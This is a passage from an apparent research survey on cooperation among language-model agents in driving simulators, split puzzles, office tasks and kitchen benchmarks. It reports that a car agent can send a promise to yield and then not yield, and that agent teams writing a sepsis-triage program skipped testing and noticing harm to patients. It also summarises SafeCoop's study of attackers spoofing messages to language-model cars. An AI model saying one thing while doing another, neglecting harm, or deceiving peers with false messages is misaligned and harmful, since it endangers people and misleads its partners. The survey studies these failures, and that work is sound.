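CoLMIN leads on all four measures by small margins. Its success rate of 0.81 doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 46, and its category results add up to 37 successes, the same as CoLMDriver's printed total. With extra traffic, the difference is two tasks. In lane changes without extra traffic, the driving score rose from 59.21 to 67.20 and the success rate rose by 13 percentage points, or one more task out of eight.

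The share of negotiations that reached a valid agreement rose from 33.9% for the baseline to 86.3%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.52 to 1.90. The driving score improved only a little, which suggests that many failed negotiations did no harm, perhaps because the fast planner avoided the collision anyway.

Which part of CoLMIN helped is harder to determine. Giving CoLMDriver a language model more than twice as large left its lane-change score almost unchanged (59.15 against 59.21), so model size alone doesn't explain the gain. But Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned CoLMIN's negotiator, whereas Liu and colleagues used a general-purpose one. The ablation shows a seven-point gain from multiple plans, but the four figures in that row are the same, after rounding, as those Liu and colleagues reported for CoLMDriver with grouping and no critic. A separate test on five difficult scenarios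 gives clearer evidence that multiple plans help. The driving score was 52.86 with one candidate plan, 66.87 with two and 80.07 with three, and a fourth plan added almost nothing.

### How much of the score comes from the other cars?

A high driving score requires good perception and steering as well as cooperation, and differences in perception and steering can outweigh differences in cooperation. Without extra traffic, CoDriving, whose cars share information, beat TCP, whose cars exchange nothing, by less than half a point. In Huang and colleagues' results with extra traffic, TCP scored 74.18 and CoDriving 64.50. TCP also came within three points of CoLMDriver, though their success rates differed more clearly, at 0.48 for TCP and 0.63 for CoLMDriver.

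Comparisons between complete systems can't isolate the benefit of cooperation, because the systems differ in other ways too. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) kept the same planner and added information in stages. The planner proposes several paths and picks one, and a separate program replaces that choice if it predicts a collision. On 85 routes in V2Xverse, a CARLA-based platform, the planner alone scored 57.6. Adding the collision check raised the score to 62.9 when the check used only the car's own sensors, and to 70.7 when it also used data from roadside sensors. About 5 of the 13 points gained therefore came from checking for collisions without any information from outside the car.

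CoSel's cars exchange detections and plans in a fixed format instead of negotiating in words. CoSel still achieved the highest average driving score, 85.8, of the systems that Li and colleagues tested on MDrive, a newer benchmark with several connected cars. This score can't be compared with CoLMIN's 90.12 because the tasks are different.

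## Do vehicles score better when they can talk to each other?

Cars can use messages to report something another driver can't see, such as a pedestrian behind a parked truck, or to settle who goes first when two cars need the same stretch of road. A report is useful if it is true and arrives in time, and the receiver can act on it alone, whereas an agreement works only if both cars accept the same plan and follow it.

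### Three blind spots and three conflicts

TalkingVehiclesGym, the simulator that Cui and colleagues built on CARLA, has six scenarios. Three of them, an overtake, a red light and a left turn, test whether vehicles can warn each other about things outside their line of sight. The other three, a different overtake, a highway merge and a highway exit, test whether vehicles can resolve conflicting plans.

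Each agent reads a text description of only what its own vehicle could sense. Every half second, it returns a driving command and a message in ordinary English. The simulator broadcasts the message to connected vehicles within range, which can use it in their next decision. A warning therefore takes at least half a second to affect another car, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 meters in that time.

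A vehicle succeeds if it reaches its destination within the time limit without a collision. The success rate for a scenario is the average over the vehicles that have a destination. A parked truck has none, so it doesn't enter the average, even if its warnings are the only reason another car survived. If $F$ is the group of cooperating vehicles and $R_i$ is the reward of vehicle $i$, the group tries to maximize

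$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \in F}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T} R_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The truck's own term is always zero. If the truck earned a point for each warning, it could score well by sending warnings that nobody needed. Counting a parked truck as a success would also hide failures, because a truck that "succeeds" every time and a car that gets through 40% of the time would average 70%.

### The same cars with and without messages

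Running the same agents with messages turned off can show whether messages made the difference, which a success rate alone doesn't show. Cui and colleagues ran this comparison with agents that used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had no practice in the scenarios.

Letting the vehicles talk to each other raised the success rate from 6.7% to 38.9% at the red light but lowered it from 66.1% to 46.7% at the highway exit.

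Talking helps in the red-light scenario because another vehicle can supply, in one sentence, a fact that a silent car can't work out by reasoning. The talking cars still failed about six times in ten, so hearing a warning and reacting correctly are separate skills.

At the exit, cars that couldn't send messages succeeded about two-thirds of the time, presumably by watching each other and adjusting their speed. Messages added new ways to fail. All the agents choose their messages and commands at the same moment, so two cars can each offer to let the other go first, both slow down, and learn only at the next decision that they made the same offer. If each then accepts the other's offer, they both speed up. A car can also promise to yield but not do it, since the message and the command are separate parts of the model's answer.

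That explanation is a guess, and the two scenarios differ in more than what the messages are used for. But the drop of almost 20 points shows that an extra channel can hurt even when agents are free to ignore it, apparently because these agents didn't know when to do so.

### Debriefing after a crash

CoopReflect is Cui and colleagues' method for teaching agents what to say and how to respond. It changes the language model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged.

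The agents first drive through a scenario, each saving its observations, commands, messages and reasoning. When the episode ends, the simulator gives each agent a reward and a sentence of feedback, for example that two named vehicles collided after two seconds, or that one vehicle stood still for too long. It also supplements the saved records with information the agent didn't have while driving, such as how the other agents responded and how much time remained before the crash.

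The full record is too long for the model to read at once, so the program picks out key moments. It favors moments just before a collision, actions that contributed to one, slowdowns that led to a standstill, and periods of frequent interaction between vehicles.

If one agent was at fault, only that agent reflects on the failure, but if the cause was poor cooperation, the whole group holds a debriefing. The first speaker reviews its own key moments and proposes a strategy for every vehicle. The others then take turns giving their side, over a fixed number of rounds. The program condenses the discussion into general lessons and a cooperative strategy, and adds both to each agent's prompt for later episodes. While driving, each agent again has only its own observations and the messages it receives.

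Agents that only reasoned step by step before acting struggled to coordinate. Agents improved modestly when each reflected alone. When they debriefed as a group, they cooperated better and their messages were easier for people to understand. Cui and colleagues then trained one compact model on what the agents had learned in the separate scenarios, and it could handle different scenarios and roles.

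CoopReflect was tested only with talking allowed, so the results don't show whether the agents improved by communicating better on the road or by learning from their debriefings. Suppose two agents agree in a debriefing after a crash that the car joining the highway always goes second. They would then merge more safely even if they couldn't exchange messages while driving. Testing debriefed agents without messages on the road would show how much of the improvement remains. Probably little would remain at the red light, since no convention can reveal a hidden car, although "always creep forward slowly" might help. At the highway exit, a convention might account for most of the improvement.

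### MDrive: 225 scenarios

Six scenarios with text descriptions can't show how much communication helps a car that has to perceive its own surroundings. *MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared complete driving systems in 225 scenarios. Systems in which cars cooperate generally did better than single-vehicle systems, but sharing perception didn't always improve planning. Negotiation generally helped, but it did harm in complex, dense traffic.

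Coscoy and colleagues divide the benchmark into three groups. The first has 46 tasks from InterDrive. The second, Interaction, has 112 scenarios with traffic that reacts to the test cars, including roundabouts, work zones, crosswalks and highway merges. A language-model agent generated 100 of these, and the other 12 come from typical pre-crash situations. The third, V2XPnP, has 67 scenarios reconstructed from recordings of real traffic.

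Li and colleagues reprint MDrive's scores for each group and add scores for their own two systems. The table gives the driving score first and the success rate second, in percent.

| System | How the cars cooperate | InterDrive | Interaction | V2XPnP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Not at all | 83.6 / 67.8 | 75.8 / 55.3 | 71.0 / 58.7 |
| CoSel's planner alone | Not at all | 86.0 / 78.8 | 76.9 / 65.6 | 83.7 / 71 |
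| CoDriving | Shared perception | 84.0 / 66.1 | 79.1 / 70.5 | 85.0 / 82.8 |
| CoLMDriver, rule-based version | Fixed rules | 83.8 / 75.1 | 66.7 / 53.7 | 77.9 / 73.1 |
| CoLMDriver | Negotiation in words | 85.3 / 76.9 | 67.9 / 51.9 | 78.3 / 75.4 |
| CoSel | Shared detections and plans | 89.6 / 81.1 | 80.5 / 68.2 | 87.3 / 84.9 |

The general advantage of cooperation depends heavily on which single-vehicle systems are in the comparison. TCP averages 76.8 across the three groups, while the other three single-vehicle systems in the original comparison average between 57.8 and 61.9. CoLMDriver averages 77.2, far ahead of those three but level with TCP. These averages give each group equal weight, and Interaction contains half of the scenarios. If every scenario counts equally, TCP leads CoLMDriver by 76.0 to 74.6, though CoLMDriver keeps its lead in success rate. Li and colleagues' later planner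 averages 82.2 without messages, almost the same as CoDriving's 82.7.

CoLMDriver's results do fit the claim about dense traffic. It beats TCP on the InterDrive tasks but trails it by about eight points on the Interaction group. On Mobility Lab's *MDrive* competition page, the organizers had predicted that cooperation would help most in dense merges and where something blocks the view. Interaction, which includes merges, is CoLMDriver's worst group.

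CoLMDriver did about as badly on Interaction when fixed rules replaced the conversation between vehicles. Its driving score was 1.2 points lower and its success rate 1.8 points higher. If the conversation were causing most of the harm, removing it should have helped more. The two versions probably share the weakness, perhaps in the software that turns a decision into a path.

The same comparison also weakens the case for negotiating in words. On the 46 InterDrive tasks, Liu and colleagues reported that negotiation scored ten points higher than fixed rules. In MDrive, the lead on those tasks is 1.5 points. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, since TCP's success rate is 50% in one and 67.8% in the other, but a lead that large should have persisted despite a change in scoring.

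### Why can a car see more and drive no better?

Li and colleagues tested CoDriving with and without shared perception on the 85 V2Xverse routes, where a roadside unit watches part of the road. The car scored 55.8 without shared perception and 59.1 with CoDriving's usual method, which combines processed sensor data from different sources. Pooling raw data instead gave a score of 56.7, and merging lists of detected objects gave 63.2. Each version ran once, so gaps of a few points could be luck. The car hit slightly more pedestrians per kilometer with the usual method than without shared perception (4.21 versus 3.99), although avoiding hidden pedestrians is one of the main reasons to share perception.

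The training data may be the reason. CoDriving learns by imitating an expert driver, so it can learn to brake for a hidden hazard only from examples in which the expert did. Li and colleagues looked at 7,158 causes of the expert's braking in the V2Xverse training data. The car could detect 97.7% of them with its own sensors, and none was a road user ahead that only the roadside unit detected. These examples therefore give a planner almost no training in using the extra information.

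CoSel avoids this problem by checking a planner's chosen path against a separate prediction of what everyone else will do, so the planner doesn't have to learn what messages mean. The predictor learns from the later movements of every road user in the recordings, and Li and colleagues can hide road users by deleting them from the car's own detections.

To test this, they staged 72 short scenarios beside a roadside unit and removed every pedestrian from the car's camera images and laser scans. CoSel collided in 19 scenarios, up from 17 with normal sensors, while CoDriving went from 19 scenarios to 32. Without the roadside unit's reports, CoSel collided in 51. The messages clearly prevented collisions here, but the test made them necessary by hiding pedestrians from the car's own sensors.

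On the ordinary routes, the roadside unit mostly reported things the car would soon have seen anyway. Li and colleagues found 303 episodes in which the planner's choice was too risky because of road users that only the unit had reported. In 73% of them, the car's own sensors confirmed the danger within six seconds, typically 1.4 seconds after the report. At 50 km/h, those 1.4 seconds give the car about 19 more meters to brake.

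### Settling who goes first without a conversation

CoSel's cars also agree on an order at junctions without negotiating. They share their positions, plans and upcoming route points, and each car runs the same calculation. The car expected to reach the point where the paths cross first has priority, and a fixed numbering breaks ties. A car with lower priority treats that point as an obstacle until the other has passed. If the car with priority can't move for a set time, it can lose its turn so that the others don't wait forever.

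When Li and colleagues turned off all messages between cars in the InterDrive tasks, 21 of the 175 cars collided with another vehicle, compared with 8 when messages were on. The difference is 7.4 collisions per 100 cars (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 13.9). This is better evidence that communication helps than a comparison between two unrelated systems. However, the messages carried both warnings and the order of priority, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

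Huang and colleagues report that negotiating in words also raises the success rate on the same 46 tasks, from 13% without negotiation to 54% when each car proposes one plan per round. But the fixed rules in Liu and colleagues' comparison reached 72%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having some order that every car follows, which a simple rule can supply immediately.

Negotiation does worse in busy scenes, possibly because other road users don't take part in the agreement. If a cyclist crosses in front of the car that was supposed to go first, the cars need time to negotiate a new order. When Huang and colleagues added pedestrians and cyclists, CoLMDriver's driving score at junctions fell from 82.07 to 63.06, and that of their own negotiating system, CoLMIN, fell from 90.71 to 66.47. TCP, in which cars exchange no information, fell only from 77.64 to 76.26 and finished well ahead of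 both. In merges, the two negotiating systems lost less than five points each.

Tests of negotiation also need a very simple baseline. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026) tested six language models in three driving scenarios where the other party's intention was hidden. The best model succeeded 68% of the time and the third best 62%. A program that always drove on, whatever the other party did, succeeded 64% of the time. A scripted expert that inferred intentions from behavior succeeded every time, so the scenarios were solvable. Without the simple program for comparison, 62% might have looked like evidence of some negotiating skill.

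### Newer models and the time it takes to talk

gpt-4o-mini is long out of date, and a newer model might well avoid the mistakes it made at the highway exit. The nearest results for newer models come from a different test. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VehicleArena*, tested nine models as drivers in simulated city traffic. Each driver also had to handle its passenger's requests, such as a change of route or some music. In 32 of the tasks, the car shared the road with three others driven by a fixed language model, Qwen3.8-27B. The cars had separate goals and no set way of communicating.

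The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, reached its destination in 65.6% of these shared-road runs. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest score for driving quality and no collisions in any task, but it arrived only 9.4% of the time. It averaged 11.4 km/h across all tasks and probably ran out of time on many of them. So a newer model can still fail by driving too cautiously, as some of the cars in InterDrive did.

Yang and colleagues also measured how each driver affected the surrounding traffic. They ran each scene twice, once with the language model driving and once with the simulator's ordinary traffic controller in the same car. With all nine models, fewer of the surrounding vehicles reached their destinations than with the ordinary controller. A success rate for the test car alone would not show this harm. TalkingVehiclesGym would show part of it because it counts every cooperating vehicle that has a destination,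 but it does not count the scripted traffic around them.

Better models may also take longer to answer. The large models in Cui and colleagues' tests were already too slow to drive in real time, so they were scored in a simulation that waited for their answers. *LACO* (2026) tries to avoid the delay of writing sentences by having cars exchange a condensed form of the language model's internal state. It also measures how long each message takes to produce and send, which doesn't show up in a success rate if the simulator pauses.

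### Messages that are wrong

Nearly all of these results assume that messages arrive and that senders are trying to help. Li and colleagues assume that every car's state arrives at every decision step, and leave delay and loss for later work. In TalkingVehiclesGym, the cooperating vehicles all aim to raise the group's total reward, so none has a reason to lie.

*SafeCoop* (2025) drops these assumptions. It studies how cars that communicate in ordinary language drive in CARLA when messages go missing, arrive again after they are out of date, or contain false information from an attacker. Bad messages can make the cars drive much worse, because a car that has learned to brake for a warning will also brake for a fake one. Checking each message against the car's own sensors and reports from other vehicles recovers part of the lost performance.

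Those checks are weakest when a warning is most valuable, because a car can't use its own cameras to confirm a warning about a pedestrian they can't see. It has to get confirmation from another source or rely on the sender.

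## Do several agents do better than one?

A single-agent control, in which one agent does the same task alone, measures what the team adds, while turning off messages measures only what communication adds. If two cooks complete 60% of their orders, they may be working well together, or one of them might have completed 60% alone. CuisineWorld's main tables have no one-agent row to distinguish these cases, and MDrive's single-vehicle systems differ from its cooperative ones in much besides cooperation.

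### Five answers against one

For a fair comparison, the single agent needs the same model, information, tools, number of attempts and computing budget as the team.

Suppose a model writes a workable cooking plan 40% of the time. Three copies each write one without talking, a simulator tries all three, and the team succeeds if any of them works. Its chance of success is

$$1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$$

Without any cooperation, the team succeeds 78% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt. One agent with three attempts would do just as well as the team. If three copies instead discuss their plans, submit one, and succeed 70% of the time, they do 30 points better than one agent with a single attempt but 8 points worse than three separate attempts.

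Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyzed a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues that had a similar result. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, one agent answering once was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote over five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time. Those five answers were the debaters' first answers, given before they had read each other's, so debating took more computation and was less accurate than voting on the first answers.

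Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also went through the tables of nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one agent's single answer and the study had also tested a stronger baseline of several separate answers. The team did not beat that stronger baseline in 53 of them. Most of the nine studies set out to question the value of teams, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field.

Giving the control one attempt per team member may still be too few, because agents in a debate also have to read each other's messages. If $K$ agents speak for $T$ rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

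$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

separate answers, where $r$ is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, that comes to 20 answers. A control limited to five answers would have a quarter of the team's budget. It could still show that the debate was a waste, if it won, but a win for the debate would prove little.

In cooking and driving tasks, adding a second agent usually also adds a second cook or car. One cook can't stir and chop at once, even with twice the thinking time. Testing one cook alone shows what the second cook adds. To see what the team loses when its members decide separately, researchers can test one model that controls both cooks, as MindAgent's dispatcher does.

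### The price of splitting a puzzle

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured that second kind of loss with puzzles. (This is a different group from the one behind Collab-Overcooked.) They split each of 32 tasks, including mazes, family trees and meeting schedules, so that neither half was enough to find the answer. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1.

The experiment covered 11 models. In one solo mode, an agent received the complete puzzle. In the other, it received the two halves separately, as a pair would see them, and had to merge them. In the paired modes, each agent had one half, and the two sent each other messages for up to 50 exchanges. The partners were either copies of the same model or two different models. Each combination of task, mode and model or pair had 50 runs.

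| Average score over 11 models | Spatial puzzles | Relational puzzles | Constraint puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, complete puzzle | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent, both halves | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two copies, one half each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |

Pairs lost about 28% of the solo score overall: 44% on spatial puzzles, 24% on relational ones and 15% on constraint puzzles. The middle row of the table shows that one agent could merge the halves with little loss. Between 80% and 86% of the gap appeared only when the model had to merge them with a partner.

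Stronger models lost less when paired with a copy of themselves. gpt-5 averaged 0.994 alone and 0.932 in a pair, while the weakest models lost about half their solo score. Pairs of different models scored higher than the average of the two models' same-model pair scores, but lower than two copies of the stronger model. Two copies of gpt-4.1-nano averaged 0.352, while gpt-4.1-nano paired with gpt-5 averaged 0.756 or 0.706, depending on which model spoke first.

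After answering, the solo agent was prompted to review its solution and could revise it. Sun, Wang and colleagues included this step because paired agents get several passes over the answer as they talk. It made almost no difference for gpt-4o-mini or gpt-5, but it raised claude-sonnet-4-5's solo score from 0.899 to 0.945. Two copies of that model averaged 0.869, so removing the step would shrink the solo agent's lead from 0.076 to 0.030, although the researchers argue that removing it would, if anything, widen the gap.

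### Where the information goes missing

Sun, Wang and colleagues had a language model check every conversation between identical partners. It checked whether each claim came from information one of the agents had, whether either agent asked its partner for a specific fact, whether the agents summarized their combined information before deciding, and whether the receiving agent worked through the answer again before the pair submitted it. Four human experts labelled 100 of the conversations, and their majority labels agreed with the model's fairly well on the first three checks and less well on the fourth.

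Failed conversations were more likely to lack each of these steps, and 67% of them lacked at least two. In one street-map puzzle, an agent running claude-sonnet-4-5 swapped rows and columns when describing its walls. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned a route around obstacles that weren't there. In a maze, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on a first move and stopped after four messages without combining their maps.

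Adding an instruction for each step to the prompt recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 52%). A prompt can't teach a model to solve mazes, so some of these failures must come from how the agents communicate. The size of the gain is less certain, because one table lists an average improvement of 0.079 and another implies 0.037.

A pair has almost no way to outperform a solo agent on these puzzles, because there is no work to divide and the solo agent starts with all the information the pair has to piece together. A pair can gain only from a second opinion, which may be why two of the stronger models did slightly better in pairs on constraint puzzles.

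### Forty-eight jobs with work to share

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-Bench*, built 48 business operations and software engineering tasks that a team could divide. Each task has between three and ten substantial branches, which depend on each other's results. In one task, workers have to allocate market places and arrange inspections to match. The benchmark doesn't assign roles, so each system decides how to organize itself.

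The single agent used ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. It was compared with four ready-made team systems that had the same model, tools and total token limit per task. The table gives the average share of goals achieved, then the share of tasks fully completed.

| System | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17.7% / 4.2% | 21.9% / 6.3% |
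| Meta-Team | 22.6% / 6.3% | 23.9% / 4.2% |
| Superagent | 9.7% / 2.1% | 7.7% / 0% |
| Magentic-One | 6.5% / 0% | 7.6% / 0% |
| AOrchestra | 5.4% / 0% | 6.0% / 0% |

Three of the four team systems did much worse than one agent, even on tasks designed for teams. Only Meta-Team achieved more of the goals than the single agent. It had first adapted its teams on a separate set of development tasks, so its small lead may come from that adaptation. With GPT-6 Luna, Meta-Team completed three tasks and the single agent completed two, but with DeepSeek-Flash these counts were reversed. Each system attempted each task only once, so a difference of one task means very little.

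The teams often failed where one worker's results had to fit another's. In the market task, AOrchestra's workers produced allocations and inspections that made sense separately, but 39 of the 48 inspections conflicted with the allocations. Much of that work can still count toward a progress score, even though the market couldn't open.

### Which tasks favor a team?

Several agents most clearly do better than one when they can work in parallel. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools, prompts and total number of steps. On financial analysis, one agent scored 0.349 and a team with a central coordinator scored 0.631, because its members could search news and company filings at the same time.

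On PlanCraft, a test of crafting objects in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent. The single agent scored 0.568, and the teams scored between 0.170 and 0.346. To make a stone wall, one agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team had one member look up the recipe, another check supplies that everyone could already see, and a third do the only necessary job.

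PlanCraft is the closest of these tasks to following a recipe, but a second worker can help more in a kitchen. Soup can boil while somebody chops, and several dishes may be due at once. A kitchen that makes one dish, in a fixed order, with one pot would be much more like PlanCraft.

Many benchmarks commonly used to test teams contain little work that agents can divide. Chen and colleagues sampled 50 tasks from each of three such benchmarks. In GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, 98% of the sampled tasks were mostly sequential, as were 74% in Terminal-Bench.

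Divided information is another reason to use several agents. If every agent starts with the same information, messages between them can't add any. They can only prompt more thinking, which one agent could do alone. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens and found that one agent matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long prompt.

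Agents that hold different information have to share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, a question with four possible answers. The clues they all held pointed to a wrong answer, and their private clues pointed to the right one. Voting without discussion, with a similar token budget, found the right answer 1% of the time. Debate raised this to 18%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. One agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. The five debaters together mentioned every private clue in only 6% of cases.

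Sometimes no single agent can have all the information a task requires, because of privacy or because the agents are in different places. A team may then be the only option, even if a single agent with full access would do better. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams under such limits. In one set of tasks, five agents each held a private calendar and had to find 20 minutes when everyone was free, without revealing their whole calendars. In others, two agents each held part of the evidence for a question, or four to eight agents collected resources on a grid where each could see only its own surroundings.

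MASBench scores performance, counts the tokens in messages between agents, and divides the score by the token count to get a score per 1,000 tokens. These are the scheduling results for DeepSeek-v3.2.

| How the agents communicated | Meetings arranged | Message tokens | Score per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 22.5% | 418 | 53.8 |
| With a record of offers and rejections | 38% | 572 | 66.4 |
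| With the record and fixed phases ending in a vote | 63% | 905 | 69.6 |

Here, the improvement justified the extra messages. But the ratio can also stay almost unchanged when success rises sharply. On the easier half of the tasks, adding the fixed phases raised success from 45% to 74%, while the score per 1,000 tokens fell from 88.8 to 88.1. A team that arranged only 10% of its meetings, using 100 tokens of messages, would score 100, higher than either. The token count also leaves out each agent's private reasoning, so it can't serve as the computing budget in a fair comparison with one agent.

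### Sensible agents in a poor group

Testing one agent alone also doesn't show how several copies will behave together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives an example in which nine agents each had to send a request to site A or site B without seeing the others' choices. A could complete six requests and B two. A shared record showed that A had recently started working, so choosing A was reasonable. In one set of 24 runs, all nine agents chose A every time, so three requests failed in each run and B went unused.

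If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. The agents had identical prompts, so no agent had instructions to choose differently from the rest. If each had chosen A with a probability of three in four, the group would have completed about 7.4 requests on average instead of six. Copies of one model can get in each other's way because they reason alike, as when two cooks both head for the nearest free board.

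Groups can also be less careful than their members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but catching 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient. Each program therefore had to favor one goal, and the researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a manager agent and eight coder agents running the same model.

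With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test set had 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of them. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer couldn't have predicted the team's behavior from the single agent's, or from the same team's behavior on the other task.

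Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. In Mythos Preview's runs, the teams of nine did each of these less often than the single agent, even though any member could have done them. Across all the models, adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the gap from 24 points to 4, so they account for about 84% of it. The same analysis explained much less on the news task.

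The transcript reader already knew how many cases each program had missed, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. Changing the team gives more direct evidence. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system generally helped, and adding a written safety specification made the improvement more reliable. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped.

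### One agent for everyone, or one each

In that experiment, all the agents had the same task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people. It compared a single coordinator that handled every user's request with a group of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The users were researchers whose jobs competed for a limited computing budget, programmers who wanted their changes merged before a deadline, or urgent patients who needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table shows the results as percentages of the best achievable result.

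| Setting | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | 84.6 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |

A fourth setting involved group orders and bookings, where coordinators honored a particular user's request about twice as often as teams.

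The causes differed by task. In the computing task, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. In the group orders, the request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed it before the message had entered its context. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without this change.

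Talking didn't always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams whose agents couldn't message each other scored 11.5 points higher than teams whose agents could, perhaps because they still shared patient notes and the calendar. Stricter booking instructions raised the messaging team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. This shows that much of the loss was avoidable, but it doesn't show that a team is better than the coordinator, whose score seems to come from runs without those instructions.

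### From the office to the kitchen

The coordinator in these tests does the same job as MindAgent's dispatcher, and the separate agents resemble decentralised cooks. The results are a good reason to expect a gap between centralised and decentralised teams in kitchens, but they are little help in estimating its size. Kitchen teams usually have two to four cooks who share one goal and act at every step. The office teams had up to 52 agents with different users, and an agent could go a whole episode without acting. Falling participation may therefore be a much smaller problem in kitchens, though it would not be visible in a joint return.

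The finding about diffusion of responsibility is harder to apply to kitchen teams. A kitchen team loses points directly when a dish burns, while the sepsis teams had to choose between two goals and check for harm that no single coder's job covered. A similar problem could arise in a kitchen if keeping the floor clear or watching the stove were nobody's job, but the benchmarks described here don't score such duties.

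Driving resembles the office tests in that each car has its own destination and passenger. But a coordinator for all traffic is unrealistic, so a single-agent control measures a loss that designers may have to accept. The checkout fix may be more useful because it needs no leader. A car could likewise check for new messages just before it enters a junction, although it can't wait for them indefinitely, as an agent with a shopping cart can.

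## Does a high score with one partner carry over to another?

A high score with one partner often doesn't carry over to another. Two copies of an agent can share a habit that works well between them but that other partners wouldn't understand. In a kitchen, one copy might always put a plate on the left end of the counter when a soup is ready, and the other might treat a plate there as the cue to serve. A new partner who leaves plates wherever there is room may put one there before the soup is ready, and the agent will try to serve too early. Researchers can't detect this problem from the score with the copy, so they have to test the agent with other partners.

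### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on nine small games. One of them, Cat & Dog, reduces the problem to one decision for each player. Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side of a wall. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, with no effect on the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which earns them 1. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and earns 0.5.

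If both players take "light on" to mean "cat", they score 10 every time. If Bob takes it to mean "dog", they score −10 every time. Removing the wall lets Bob see the animal and gives −5 + 10 = 5 with any sensible partner. Let $q$ be the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. Using the light is worth

$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

on average, which is more than 5 only if $q$ is above 0.75. Nothing in the rules favors either meaning, so an Alice who has never met Bob should remove the wall.

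A cross-play table lists the score of every agent paired with every other. For example, a table might compare three agents. The first uses the light to mean "cat", and the second uses it to mean "dog". The third removes the wall when it plays Alice, and declines to guess when it plays Bob and has only the light to go on. Each pair plays with each agent as Alice, and the table gives the average score.

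| | Light means cat | Light means dog | Removes the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light means cat | 10 | −10 | 2.75 |
| Light means dog | −10 | 10 | 2.75 |
| Removes the wall | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5 |

The self-play scores, on the diagonal, average 8.33, and the three pairings of different agents average −1.5. The agent that removes the wall scores lowest in self-play but highest with different partners, averaging 2.75 compared with −3.63 for each of the other two agents.

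### Did the original kitchens test this?

An agent can also score low with an unfamiliar partner because it lacks experience, not because their conventions clash. If it has practiced only with a copy of itself that walks clockwise, it has never met a cook coming the other way and may not know what to do.

Gessler and colleagues argued in 2025 that most failures in the original Overcooked-AI layouts happen because agents face situations they didn't see in training. When the training also included situations that an unfamiliar partner might create, separately trained agents cooked well together, although nothing in the method taught them to reason about a partner. The original layouts are therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination, since an agent can pass by training on a wide enough range of situations.

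In their replacement, OvercookedV2, a cook that knows the hidden recipe has to communicate it through its actions. Practicing from a wide range of situations was no longer enough in these kitchens. Some layouts also require the pair to invent a signal during the game and stick to it, so agents must be able to adapt as they play.

GPT-4 had never practiced with a copy of itself, so it had not come to rely on the narrow set of situations that such practice makes familiar. That alone might explain why it coped fairly well with the human proxy in the five original layouts, even if it has no particular skill at understanding a partner.

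### Partners with their own tastes

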